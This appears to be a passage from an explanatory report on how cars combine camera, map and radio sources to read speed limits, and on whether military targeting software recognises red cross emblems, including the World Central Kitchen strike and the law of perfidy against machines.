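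Most incidents came after the update, but they did not necessarily become more frequent, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update and the period since then is several times as long. NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Even so, the later incidents show that the update did not solve the whole problem, and NHTSA has not yet established whether they began with a signal the cars failed to recognise, a wrong answer from a remote assistant or another faulty decision.

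## Speed limits read from both a camera and a map

A digital map can store the speed limit for each stretch of road, giving a car a second source for the number on a sign, which lidar and radar cannot reliably read. Engineers call this redundancy. Intelligent speed assistance works out the current speed limit, displays it, and warns or slows a driver who exceeds it. The European Union's rules on these systems show how far the law requires carmakers to provide redundancy.

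### What new cars must do

New vehicle types have had to include the system since 6 July 2022, and all new cars, vans, lorries and buses since 7 July 2024 (European Commission, 2021). An annex to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (European Commission, 2021) sets out the technical requirements. Every system must display the limit at least when the car is exceeding it, and must also either warn the driver or limit the car's speed.

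A system can warn the driver with a flashing symbol followed by a sound or a signal through the accelerator pedal, or just by making the pedal harder to press. The sound starts after three seconds if the car is at least 30 per cent over the limit and after six if it is barely over. It lasts no more than five seconds. A system that limits speed reduces engine power. In cars and vans it may also brake, but the deceleration may not exceed 3 m/s².

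The driver can override the speed control by pressing the accelerator harder, and can switch the system off until the next start. In a Tesla, tapping the speed limit symbol silences the warning, according to Schwarzer's *Traffic sign recognition and ISA*. The driver remains responsible for obeying the real limit, whatever the display shows.

These rules reduce the harm from a misread sign. If a car passes a 30 km/h sign at 50 km/h and the software reads 80, the driver gets no warning, but the system does not speed the car up. If the software reads an 80 sign as 30, the car warns the driver or slows down, and the driver can overrule it. A misreading is more dangerous when cruise control uses it to set the car's speed, as in the Tesla that McAfee tested.

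### Which sources the law allows

An intelligent speed assist system may use road signs, map data, signals from roadside equipment and real-time information from other vehicles. The law does not require a map. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mobileye launches camera-only intelligent speed assist to meet new EU standards* reports that a camera-only system gained approval across Europe.

A stored map alone would not be enough for approval, because one of the tests uses signs that the map does not contain. Testers put up at least three different speed limit signs, including an electronic one. On a public road, these must differ from the signs that normally stand there. The car must display each limit no later than two seconds after passing the sign. The test is meant to ensure that cars recognise temporary signs, such as those at roadworks.

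The other main test is a 400-kilometre drive on public roads. Urban roads, country roads and motorways must each make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15 per cent of the distance must be in darkness. The result is a share of distance:

accuracy = (distance with the correct limit / total distance that counts) × 100%

A system passes if it has the correct limit for at least 90 per cent of the whole distance and at least 80 per cent on each type of road. It can therefore be wrong for up to 40 of the 400 kilometres and still pass.

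Neither test includes altered signs. The requirements cover only signs without significant damage, and the annex gives vandalism, fading and bending as examples. Nothing may cover the sign, and the view of it must be clear for at least one second. The annex does require makers to explain how they protect the system against simple unauthorised modification, but this applies to the equipment in the car, not the sign.

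Other rules and standards apply to the car more broadly. UN Regulation 155 covers vehicle cybersecurity, ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that fall short without being faulty, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. An altered sign does not clearly belong to any one of these fields, because it can be a deliberate attack even though the attacker never touches the car and the software that misreads the sign is working as designed.

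### Accuracy by distance and by sign

Measuring accuracy by distance gives more weight to long roads with few signs. Suppose a car reads one motorway sign correctly and drives 30 kilometres where that limit applies, then misses three signs in a village and shows the wrong limit for one kilometre. The car showed the correct limit for 97 per cent of the distance, although it read only one of the four signs correctly.

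Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, measured both figures in three cars, driving a little over 4,500 miles in total. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports the results for the best and worst cars, and *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* (Auto Express) reports those for the third.

| Car | Correct limit, by distance | Correct limit, by change of limit |
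|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

All three cars would have met the European threshold of 90 per cent overall, although the MG showed the wrong limit at about one change in four. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that Thatcham ignored delays of up to two seconds, so slow displays do not explain the errors. The cars drove on British roads, so the figures may differ elsewhere in Europe.

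Yousif Al-Ani of Thatcham told Auto Express that when the Tesla's reading was wrong, it was usually 10 mph too high or too low, while the BMW's was often much further out. The Tesla had trouble in the countryside, where its map data was poorer, and with LED signs, so both its map and its camera seem to have had weaknesses.

Every car sometimes displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, such as 5, 15 or 100 mph. Al-Ani suggested filtering out such values, an easy check that would also stop cruise control from acting on them. But the filter would not help when a car misreads a 30 km/h sign as 80, because both are normal limits in much of Europe.

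Autocar reports that Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, is introducing road tests of about 1,200 miles in at least three European countries. Its existing test drive covers 60 miles. In its protocol for lorries, Euro NCAP (2025) describes its test as an independent check on the maker's evidence, not as statistically significant proof that a system is accurate enough throughout Europe.

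The published results from Thatcham's drives concern ordinary errors, not deliberately altered signs. They still matter for attacks because a driver who is used to false warnings is more likely to ignore a correct one or switch the system off. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2026) notes that the Commission has committed to evaluating the underlying vehicle safety law in 2027. The evaluation would be an opportunity to measure accuracy by sign, as Thatcham proposes, and to add altered signs to the tests.

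### When the map is right and when it is not

If a camera misreads a 30 sign as 80 and the map has the correct limit for that street, the disagreement gives the car a reason to distrust the camera. More camera images cannot provide this check when the same sticker or shadow misleads the software in all of them. The car can also use the map to question a false sign if the map shows that no sign belongs there.

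At roadworks, the map is wrong instead. The camera correctly reads the temporary sign, but the map still has the old limit. The same happens when an electronic sign lowers the limit for heavy traffic or when a council turns a street into a 30 zone. At a new junction, the map may have no information or may place the car on the old road.

Carmakers must offer map updates at least once a year. These must be free for the first seven years after the vehicle is made, after which carmakers may charge a reasonable fee. A map can therefore be almost a year out of date even if the owner installs every update, and older if the owner doesn't. Carmakers that use maps must also assess how reliable the data are across the EU. *Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework for In-Vehicle Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Systems* (van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard, 2025) offers a way to judge their quality.

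Limits that apply only at certain times are difficult even with an accurate map. The European rules do not require a system to account for the time of day, and a system that cannot do so may assume the most common condition. In a road trial of a Tesla in Australia, described by the University of Queensland (2026), drivers had to intervene more than 90 per cent of the time at time-restricted limits such as school zones. The car once obeyed a school-zone limit in the evening, long after school had finished.

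A second source can also introduce an error when the camera has read a sign correctly. In July 2026, Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, drove a Tesla with the company's supervised self-driving system for about 400 kilometres. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reports that the car's screen showed it had recognised 30 km/h signs but often displayed a limit of 50 km/h. On most of the 30 km/h stretches that the group tested around Brussels, the car exceeded the limit, averaging 44 km/h. The report does not establish the cause, which could be an outdated map that took priority over the camera or software that ended the 30 km/h zone too early.

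A car that gave its map priority over an unfamiliar sign would fail the first European approval test, because the testers deliberately use signs that the map does not contain. An approved car therefore cannot reject a reading merely because it differs from the map. This is sensible for roadworks, but a false sign looks much like a new temporary one to the car.

### Radio messages as a third source

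Roadside equipment can also send the limit to cars by radio. A road authority can update the message as soon as the limit changes, so it could confirm a temporary sign that is missing from the map. Stickers and shadows don't affect the message, and a car can receive it even when a lorry hides the sign. ETSC welcomed the Commission's promise to support wider use of such links between vehicles and roads.

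A digital signature protects these messages against forgery. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a code from the message, and the car checks the code with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone changes the message or sends one without the secret key. It does not test whether the message is true, so if a roadside unit keeps sending a limit of 50 after workers have put up a 30 sign, the signature is still valid.

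In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (November 2026) simulated the effects of false messages from authorised senders. The simulation covered an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles. Of these, 374 sent false messages about such things as their speed, position or emergency braking, and 150 others adjusted their speed in response to the messages they received. The team switched off message signatures, which suits the case of a malicious sender with a valid key, but the study therefore does not measure how many other attacks signatures would block.

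The simulation produced 66 collisions without attacks and 105 when the attackers misreported their speed and similar data. The nine other attack runs, including one that combined every type of attack, produced between 60 and 76. The team ran each case once in a single traffic scenario, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Only 17 of the 105 collisions involved a vehicle that was acting on a false message at the time. The team had also disabled the simulator's safe-speed check for vehicles following such commands, so the totals do not predict accidents on real roads.

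In one attack, a stationary vehicle reported that it was moving fast, and the car behind accelerated into it about two seconds later. The application controlling the car behind had relied on the reported motion, which radar or a camera could have contradicted. In another attack, a false message made a car start to move. That car accurately reported its movement, and a second car accelerated in response. The second car could not have prevented this by detecting false messages, because the message it acted on was accurate.

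The attackers in these experiments were vehicles, and none sent a speed limit from roadside equipment. The study therefore shows a general weakness in relying on authorised senders, but it did not measure how often a false speed limit would mislead a car.

### Two sources that fail together

Suppose a camera and a map each give the wrong limit once in 100 cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in one case in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01).

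Now suppose a tenth of each source's errors come from a cause that affects both. That common cause produces a joint failure in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of cases. The other nine-tenths of the errors are independent and coincide in 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. In general, if *p* is the failure rate of each source and *β* the share of failures with a common cause, the rate of joint failure is approximately:

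*P*(both fail) = *βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]²

The result is 0.00108, or about one case in 925, which is some 11 times the rate with independent errors. The common cause accounts for more than 90% of it, so improving the map's ordinary accuracy would make little difference. Adding a third source with the same failure rate and common cause would reduce the figure only to just over 0.001.

A single error could plausibly affect several sources of the speed limit. If a map company updates its data from the cameras of passing cars, a sign that misleads those cameras can put the same error into the map. Cars can also pass a misreading to one another if they share what they have read, as the European rules allow. A map, an electronic sign and a radio message may all depend on the same road authority's database, and an error there would make all three give the same wrong limit.

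A deliberate attack also raises the camera's failure rate in this calculation, from 0.01 to nearly 1 if the altered sign reliably misleads the camera. Both sources are then wrong in about 1 case in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, even if their errors have no common cause. The map still reduces the danger about a hundredfold.

### When the sources disagree

If the camera and the map are each wrong in one case out of 100, and their errors are independent, both are wrong in one case out of 10,000 and exactly one is wrong in 198 out of 10,000. Disagreements are therefore far more common than joint failures, and the car needs a rule for handling them.

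The car could stop if either the camera or the map reports a stop sign, or only if both do. The table assumes that each source misses 1 per cent of stop signs and reports one at 1 per cent of junctions that have none.

| Rule | Errors | Real stop sign missed | Stop without a real sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if either source reports a sign | Independent | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Stop if either source reports a sign | A tenth have a common cause | 0.11% | 1.89% |
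| Stop only if both report a sign | Independent | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Stop only if both report a sign | A tenth have a common cause | 1.89% | 0.11% |

A car that stops when either the camera or the map reports a stop sign rarely misses one, but it makes nearly twice as many false stops as a car that relies on a single source. Requiring both reports makes false stops rare but nearly doubles the missed signs. The absolute numbers can differ greatly because most junctions have no stop sign. Suppose 10,000 out of 100,000 junctions have one, and each source is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the other. Stopping on either report then leads to one missed sign and about 1,790 false stops, while requiring both leads to 199 missed signs and nine false stops. Which rule is better depends on how dangerous each error is, and missing a stop sign at a busy crossing is usually worse than stopping unnecessarily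 on an empty street.

Stopping when either the camera or the map reports a stop sign protects a car against hidden signs, while requiring both reports protects it against false ones. Both protections depend on the map being right about the junction, and the same trade-off applies to late fusion of camera and lidar data. Cars that remember signs remain as exposed to false ones as before if they stop on either report.

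When the camera and the map give different speed limits, the cautious rule is to use the lower one. This corrects a 30 that the camera has misread as 80, but it also makes the car obey a false 5 km/h sign like the one Ma and colleagues tested. The rule may not be legal for speed assistance in Europe, because a car that always chose the lower limit would fail the test if the testers put up a sign with a higher limit than the one in the map.

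A car with a driver can leave some of these conflicts unresolved. The European rules already provide for a question mark beside an assumed limit in some cases where the system cannot determine the real one, and a similar mark could tell the driver that the camera and the map disagree. A driverless car has to choose a speed. Slowing gradually gives it time to find another sign or receive a radio message. If it braked hard at every disagreement, an outdated map would endanger the traffic behind.

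## Whether targeting software recognises the red cross

Hardly anyone outside the armed forces knows whether targeting software recognises a red cross. Such software now examines some of the images used in decisions to fire, either to suggest targets to an operator or to guide a weapon that selects its own. Armies can also identify hospitals and aid convoys from lists of places they must not attack and routes agreed in advance with aid organisations, much as a car whose camera misses a speed limit sign may still find the limit in its map. If that information never reaches the people who decide to fire, the marking on the roof of a hospital or aid vehicle may be all that can prevent a mistake.

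### The emblems and the law

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal have the same legal meaning. On a white background, they mark medical and religious personnel, medical units such as hospitals, and medical transport. According to the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, a large emblem in wartime signals protection, while a small one shows only a link with the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement. Other signs mark cultural property, civil defence and dangerous installations such as dams, but none marks ordinary civilians. An attacker has to establish that a target is military, and a missing emblem is not evidence of that.

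Software that found every red cross would still miss the many protected places that do not display one. A hospital without the emblem has the same legal protection as one with it, and deliberately attacking either is a war crime. According to the British policy institute Chatham House, nobody has to display the emblem, and armies sometimes leave medical posts near the front unmarked because a red cross could reveal camouflaged units. In Syria, many hospitals in opposition areas had no emblem, which the *Practical Guide* links to national laws that let the defence ministry decide who may use it.

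The logo of an aid organisation shows which relief workers belong to it, but it is not a protective emblem. The workers have legal protection of their own. The difference also matters in practice for software, because the three medical emblems have fixed shapes, while aid logos vary widely in colour and design and new ones keep appearing.

### What people and cameras could see

The best public measurements of the emblem's visibility are more than thirty years old and used human observers. *Visibility of the distinctive emblem on medical establishments, units, and transports* (Cauderay, 1990) reports trials that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) ran with the Swiss army and a British lifeboat service in 1989 and 1990. The table gives the daytime results from the air and at sea. Its last column gives the distance at which a 60-centimetre road sign would look as large as the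 emblem did, calculated from the formula for a sign's width in an image.

| Emblem and width | Result | Equivalent distance for a road sign |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross flag, 10 m | No longer visible at 5,000 m | 300 m |
| Red cross flag, 5 m | No longer recognisable at 3,000 m | 360 m |
| Red crescent flag, 3 m | Barely discernible at 2,000 m | 400 m |
| Red cross on an ambulance, 1 m | Not visible at 1,000 m, the shortest distance tried | 600 m |
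| Red cross on a lifeboat, 2 m | Recognisable up to about 700 m | 210 m |

Observers on the ground could identify the armbands and tabards of medical staff with certainty only at 100 metres. The flights over the flags took place in weather that Cauderay considered ideal and expected on about one day in five. Many weapons have a range much longer than these distances. In *The identification of medical aircraft in periods of armed conflict*, Eberlin (1982) had already warned that homing missiles could hit a medical aircraft from too far away for anyone to see its emblem.

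At night, the emblem's visibility depended greatly on its material. Through an image intensifier, which amplifies faint light, a painted red cross on one ambulance was clear at 50 metres, while a fluorescent sticker on another was invisible. A thermal camera did not show the red cross on any of the test boards, even at 50 metres. On the vehicles, engine heat obscured the emblems.

Loye (1997), in *Making the distinctive emblem visible to thermal imaging cameras*, explains why. A thermal camera detects heat radiation, at wavelengths about ten times longer than the near-infrared light in the road sign attacks. It registers differences in temperature and not in colour, and the red and white parts of an ordinary emblem are equally warm. In simplified form, the signal from a surface is:

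signal = *ε* × *B*(*T*) + (1 − *ε*) × *B*(*T*sky)

Here *B*(*T*) is the radiation that a perfect emitter gives off at temperature *T*, and *ε* is the share of it that the real surface emits. The second term is the sky radiation that the surface reflects. Red and white paint have nearly the same *ε*, so the cross disappears into its background. A cross made from low-*ε* tape would in principle stand out, because the tape reflects the sky, and a clear sky looks very cold to the camera.

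The ICRC tested such tapes between 1993 and 1995. When a Swiss aircraft flew over four flags, 2 to 10 metres wide, on a roof, its thermal camera showed the crosses by day and night, though dew made them fainter. Crosses on a lifeboat were hard to identify in rain and under thick cloud, and the results were still unsatisfactory after the cloud lifted. The formula suggests that weather matters so much because low cloud is far warmer than a clear sky and a film of water has an *ε* close to 1, both of which reduce the contrast. Loye nevertheless concluded that medical services had to use thermal tape wherever armies used thermal cameras.

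Today's drones have much better cameras than the observers of 1989 had. A lens with ten times the focal length makes an emblem the same size in the image from ten times the distance, so the ranges in the table don't show how far away a drone can see an emblem by day. But magnification cannot restore the contrast missing from a thermal image, whether the image goes to an operator or a detector.

### A demonstration without a success rate

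The public evidence on software comes mainly from one demonstration. In *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021) ran Faster R-CNN, the standard detector also used in the stop-sign research, on video of a mobile military hospital. The detector drew boxes around tents and trucks, and smaller boxes around the red crosses on them. When a red cross lay inside the box for a tent, a simple rule could label the tent as carrying the emblem.

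The demonstration shows that an ordinary detector can learn to find a red cross in a clear view, as expected for a bold symbol in two colours. The account gives no recognition rate, range of distances or number of false detections. The rule for linking a cross to a tent can also go wrong, because a flag on a pole in front of a tent would appear in the image to be on the tent.

Research on road signs, with its thousands of photographs and its tests on production cars, is far ahead of research on emblems, which still lacks a basic first step. No one has published a figure for how often a detector finds an unaltered red cross from the air. Without that figure, nobody could tell an attack's effect from the detector's ordinary misses.

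Devitt and colleagues report no attack on an emblem recogniser, nor does the ICRC from its trials. There may be no published experiment of this kind, though armed forces may have run such tests in secret. Faster R-CNN's failures on altered stop signs are a reason to test it on emblems, but they don't show how often it would fail on them.

### The World Central Kitchen strike

On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones struck three vehicles of the American aid organisation World Central Kitchen on a coast road in Gaza, killing seven people. The vehicles had the organisation's logo on their roofs. No source suggests that anyone had altered the logo to mislead a camera, so the case shows that a marking can fail to protect vehicles even without an adversarial attack.

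Australia, which lost a citizen in the strike, sent Air Chief Marshal Mark Binskin to examine Israel's response. According to his *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel’s Response* (2024), published by the Australian foreign ministry (DFAT), World Central Kitchen had agreed the mission with the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) in advance, including the vehicles, people and route. The details did not reach the brigade or the drone operator. After dark, the operator saw a man on one of the aid trucks fire into the air, and the brigade's officers concluded that Hamas was hijacking the convoy. The man belonged to a local security force that World Central Kitchen had hired for the trucks.

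At the warehouse, the officers asked to strike the escort vehicles, but their superiors refused because the aid trucks were too close. An operator then mistakenly reported that someone had put a gun into one of World Central Kitchen's vehicles. When the vehicles left, the brigade decided it could now attack them. The vehicle with the gunmen had gone the other way, and a second drone followed it north for about three minutes. Between 23:09 and 23:13, the brigade struck the aid workers' three vehicles one after another, as survivors moved from the first to the second and then to the third.

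The IDF's inquiry found that the drone operators could not see the roof stickers at night. Army officials also told reporters that operators could not see the words in the dark, according to PBS's *Israeli military dismisses 2 officers over drone strikes*. A thermal camera would explain this, since printed lettering usually has the same temperature as its background, but neither account specifies the type of camera. Binskin watched 90 minutes of unedited drone video and found it clearer than the grainy clip the IDF had shown to diplomats. His report repeats the finding about the stickers but does not describe how the roofs looked to him.

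Others dispute it. The investigative group Bellingcat (*Strike That Killed World Central Kitchen Workers*, 2024) judged from photographs that at least one roof logo would probably have been visible from above, depending on the drone's optics. World Central Kitchen (2026) maintains that the IDF had "full visual clarity" on clearly marked vehicles and knew that the team was unarmed. Releasing the video would help settle whether the logos were visible. The audio might show whether anyone mentioned them, but Israel withheld it from Binskin (Declassified Australia, *Evidence Withheld in Israeli Killings of Aid Workers*, 2024).

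The legal consequences are also in dispute. The IDF's *Conclusion of the Investigation Into the Incident* (2024) called the strike a grave mistake that seriously violated the army's procedures. The army dismissed two officers from their posts and reprimanded three. The IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026) announced in August 2026 that there would be no criminal investigation. It does not mention the roof logos, but it does mention that the vehicles left the agreed route. Binskin had concluded that this did not contribute to the strike, because the officers had decided to strike before the vehicles turned off. Australia, Canada and Britain called the announcement "shameful" in DFAT's *Israel closing the investigation into strikes on World Central Kitchen convoy* (2026). A British inquest is likely to examine the army's role, according to The Jewish Chronicle's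 *Inquest into World Central Kitchen strike that killed British aid workers* (2026).

None of these accounts gives evidence that AI chose the vehicles or misread their markings. Binskin's report attributes the deaths to human errors and does not mention AI.

An emblem recogniser would probably not have saved the aid workers. They carried a logo rather than a red cross, which they had no right to use because they were delivering food, not medical care. Software trained to recognise the logo would have needed an image in which it was visible. Even then, it might not have been enough, because the officers believed that Hamas had taken over the convoy, and a logo does not show who is inside a car. The agreed movement plan could have corrected that belief, but the brigade did not have it.

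Markings can also fail simply because troops can't see them from where they are. In February 2024, Israeli troops fired a shell at a building in Khan Yunis that housed staff of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, killing two women. According to the IDF, the charity's sign was on the front of the building, while the troops were behind the building and lacked up-to-date information that the charity was using it.

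### The case for an automatic check

Devitt and colleagues argue for software that can only prevent attacks. Their proposed "MinAI" would look only for things that nobody may attack, such as a red cross or a person surrendering, and object if it found one. People would still make every decision to strike. "MaxAI", which they consider a remote prospect, would weigh everything that the law and ethics require, including whether an attack is proportionate, and might itself decide to kill.

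Devitt and colleagues mainly cite evidence that humans often make mistakes. An analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians attributed the vast majority to mistakes, such as overlooking civilians or taking them for fighters. In Yemen, the Saudi-led coalition repeatedly hit hospitals that displayed a red crescent and were on its no-strike list. Most of these attacks were on targets identified at short notice, which left little time to consult the list. Such attacks are the strongest case for an automatic check, because software could examine the image in the seconds available. The check would help only an army that intended to obey the law, and Devitt and colleagues also cite evidence that Russia and Syria attacked medical facilities deliberately.

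Laurent Gisel of the ICRC made a second, historical argument while defending a digital version of the emblem. He told Swissinfo that when states adopted the red cross in 1864, some might have feared that marked ambulances would attract more fire, but that the opposite happened. His example supports making protected places easier to recognise, but it concerns soldiers who could see an ambulance for themselves, so it provides little evidence of how well software would recognise one.

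### What American policy requires

*A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, an April 2026 article in the American online security-law journal Just Security, proposed making recognition compulsory. According to the article, the US Defense Department has no specific rule that targeting software must recognise aid workers or protective emblems, and no standard for measuring whether it does. Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, requires lawyers to review such weapons before the department buys or modifies them, and requires people to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. A reviewer could ask about emblems but has no set test to apply.

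The article argues that this falls short of the duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, which Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out. The United States has never ratified that protocol, so the argument depends on the same duty in customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

Its central proposal is a pass/fail test that software fails if it recommends a strike when a protective emblem is present. Before deployment, commanders would also have to confirm that a system had been tested for local aid organisations and civilian conditions. The ICRC would help set standards for training data, and Congress would require the department to disclose when targeting software had played a part in harming civilians. The article calls emblem recognition an achievable first step that would not by itself end civilian harm.

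The article states that emblems "appear" to be absent from military training data or to be treated as background, but it cites no inspection of the data, most of which is secret. It also suggests that software looking for car bombs may have contributed to two strikes on families seen loading water containers, in Kabul in 2021 and Lebanon in 2023, but acknowledges that outsiders cannot know how those targets were selected.

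A pass/fail test would also need details that the article leaves open. Software that never recommended a strike would pass, so the test must also measure false objections. Demonstrating a low failure rate takes many trials. Software that misses 1 per cent of emblems still has about a one in 20 chance of getting through 299 independent trials without a miss (0.99 to the power of 299). Thousands of images of one ambulance in sunshine would not count as independent trials, and they would not test how the software performs with a thermal camera at night. The ICRC's old trials suggest varying the emblem's size and material, the distance, the weather and the type of camera.

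### Misuse, unmarked civilians and false confidence

The most basic doubt is that most people with a right to protection carry no emblem. The Just Security article opens with four strikes, on a car in Kabul, a family in Lebanon, the World Central Kitchen convoy and a school in Iran. It describes only the convoy as marked, with a logo rather than a protective emblem. Software that passed the proposed test on red crosses could have recommended all four strikes. The danger increases if operators start to treat the absence of a warning as a sign that a target is lawful. MinAI could avoid this in principle, because it never approves a strike, but a busy operator may forget that the absence of a warning is not approval.

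Another objection is that if software always blocked strikes on marked vehicles, fighters would have more reason to use false markings. JNS's *Israel kills five armed terrorists posing as part of World Central Kitchen* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Israel said it had killed five armed men in a vehicle with World Central Kitchen's logo, and that the organisation had confirmed the vehicle was not its own. Just Security answers that an enemy's crimes do not remove the duty to protect civilians. Devitt and colleagues accept that a false reading could stop a lawful attack. They expect honest errors to be rare but give no rate, and they would leave deliberate deception to new legal rules. An army that found such errors stopped too many lawful attacks might switch the software off, as some drivers do with speed warnings.

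The third concern is that false confidence could cancel the benefit of the check. Suppose an operator misses one emblem in ten and the software misses one in five. If their errors are independent, both miss the same emblem in one case out of 50 (0.1 × 0.2), a fivefold improvement over the operator alone. But if the operator relies on the software and starts to miss half of all emblems, both miss the same emblem in one case out of ten (0.5 × 0.2), which is no better than the operator's original error rate. Finding out whether operators would relax that much would require experiments with people, which Devitt and colleagues do not report.

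A shared thermal camera would also make the operator and the software fail together, because neither could find an ordinary red cross in its image. A second check on that image adds little unless it also uses another source, such as an up-to-date no-strike list, an aid convoy's agreed route or a radio beacon on the vehicle.

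## Patterns that fake or erase protected status, and the law

Lawyers who discuss how an enemy might deceive military software cite a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labelled as a rifle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, photographed the turtle 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier called it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and recognised a turtle in two. It recognised an unaltered print of the same turtle every time. It labelled a baseball meant to pass for an espresso as an espresso in only 59 of 100 photographs.

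Other accounts make the result sound stronger. The researchers' own web page, labsix's *physical objects that fool neural nets*, says the classifier labelled the turtle a rifle "at every viewpoint", but the 82 per cent figure does not support that claim.

The experiment is nine years old and was not about weapons. The researchers picked "rifle" at random from the categories used by Google's InceptionV3, a general-purpose network that labelled 78 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. They had full access to the network. An autonomous gun would have to find a small object in someone's hand from a distance, using software that its maker keeps secret. Stickers that worked on research networks mostly failed on production cars, and nobody has published a comparable test on a weapon.

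Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, based an explicitly fictional scenario on the turtle for the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024). An army called Alpha occupies a town and guards it with automated sentry guns, which kill dozens of civilians on their way home from the market. All the victims were carrying turtle figurines, which Alpha's enemy, Beta, had handed out because the guns' software would classify them as rifles. Kwik writes that this could happen with today's technology, but the experiment he cites does not show that.

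In the story, software mistakes people entitled to protection for targets. The opposite deception makes fighters look protected, so that a weapon spares them. The law on turning a weapon against civilians is fairly clear, but there is dispute over whether it forbids disguising fighters in a way that deceives only a machine.

### Article 37, element by element

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, which means inviting the adversary to trust in a legal protection, with the intent to betray that trust. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a guide from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE), divides the rule into four conditions. Another of Kwik's hypothetical cases shows how they work. Soldiers wear something that makes an unmanned tank's software label them as Red Cross staff, and the tank holds its fire.

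The first condition is that the deception must concern a protection that the law of war provides. A pattern that makes the software label soldiers as Red Cross staff or civilians would meet this condition, because both groups have such protection. A pattern that merely stops the software from detecting the soldiers would not, so it cannot be perfidious, even though the tank holds its fire in both cases. It resembles camouflage, which Article 37 lists as a lawful ruse.

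Next, the deception must invite the adversary's confidence. Most of the legal debate is about this condition, and it is unclear whether a deception can meet it when no person on the other side sees or believes anything.

The third condition is intent to betray that confidence. Kwik points out that the soldiers' side may be able to tell only that the enemy's tank does not fire, not whether its software has labelled the soldiers as medics, civilians or bushes. Soldiers who wanted to be invisible and were labelled as medics by accident would hardly have intended to abuse that label.

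Finally, someone must die or suffer injury. The ICRC also counts capture, but the United States does not. Damage to property is not enough, so soldiers who use the false label to destroy an empty tank do not break this rule. The victim need not be the one who was deceived. Price (2020) repeats an example in which an army offers by email to surrender and then ambushes the unit sent to accept. The members of that unit need not have known about the email. By the same logic, deceiving a sentry gun could be perfidy if the fighters then shot soldiers asleep in the camp behind it.

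A separate rule, in Article 38, bans any improper use of the red cross and similar emblems. A violation requires neither a death nor an intent to betray. Kwik and Wiese conclude in *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (Lieber Institute, 2025) that it probably makes no difference whether the misuse deceives a person or a machine, because the misuse is itself the violation. Painting a red cross on an armed vehicle is therefore illegal even if it deceives nobody.

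### Whether perfidy needs a human who believes

Price, a lawyer in the US Marine Corps, makes the fullest case that perfidy requires a deceived human. Article 37 describes an adversary who has confidence and is led to believe something, and computers have no beliefs. The International Criminal Court's definition of the crime refers to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons", and American law on military commissions uses similar words.

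Price also argues from the purpose of the rule, which is to preserve enough trust between enemies for them to accept a surrender or spare a hospital. In his view, it was never meant to give armies confidence in their own computers. An army may legally use its enemy's passwords, for instance, because the enemy is responsible for guarding them.

Most of the experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential but unofficial 2017 guide to the law on cyber operations, took the opposite view. CCDCOE's *Scenario 15* applies both views to an invented case in which a state's hackers kill an enemy commander through his insulin pump, using software that poses as a medical provider. The killing is perfidy if gaining the confidence of a computer system is enough, but not if a person has to be deceived, because nobody made a judgement about the false provider.

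Price admits that the human reading can seem arbitrary. If malware posing as a manufacturer's update kills an officer through a pacemaker, it is perfidy if the officer has to tap "accept" on a phone, but not if the pacemaker installs the update by itself. He answers that killing a combatant without deceiving anyone leaves trust between people intact, and adds that a computer does not act on a program's legal status. This last point holds for a pacemaker, but much less for targeting software built to hold fire when it detects a red cross. Such software applies a legal rule on behalf of the army that fields it, so deceiving it exploits that army's respect for the rule.

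In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (June 2026), White, Kwik and Velenczei imagine an unmanned convoy whose signals and movements make the enemy's software classify it as medical. A second system accepts the classification and withholds fire, and minutes later the convoy launches drones that kill people. No human has misread anything. Under their functional reading of the existing Article 37, this is perfidy if a false sign of protection led the system to hold back as the law requires and the other side deliberately exploited this to harm people.

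The history of the rule gives them some support. *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* (Onishi, 2023) cites a statement by Ireland during the negotiations in the 1970s that many of the rules depend on combatants' will to apply them, so anything that weakens that will is especially harmful. An army that loses soldiers because its software treated a false red cross as real has the same reason to stop respecting real ones as an army whose sentries were deceived. Kwik has moved towards this view since *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), in which he still preferred the human reading on the grounds that machines only execute their programming.

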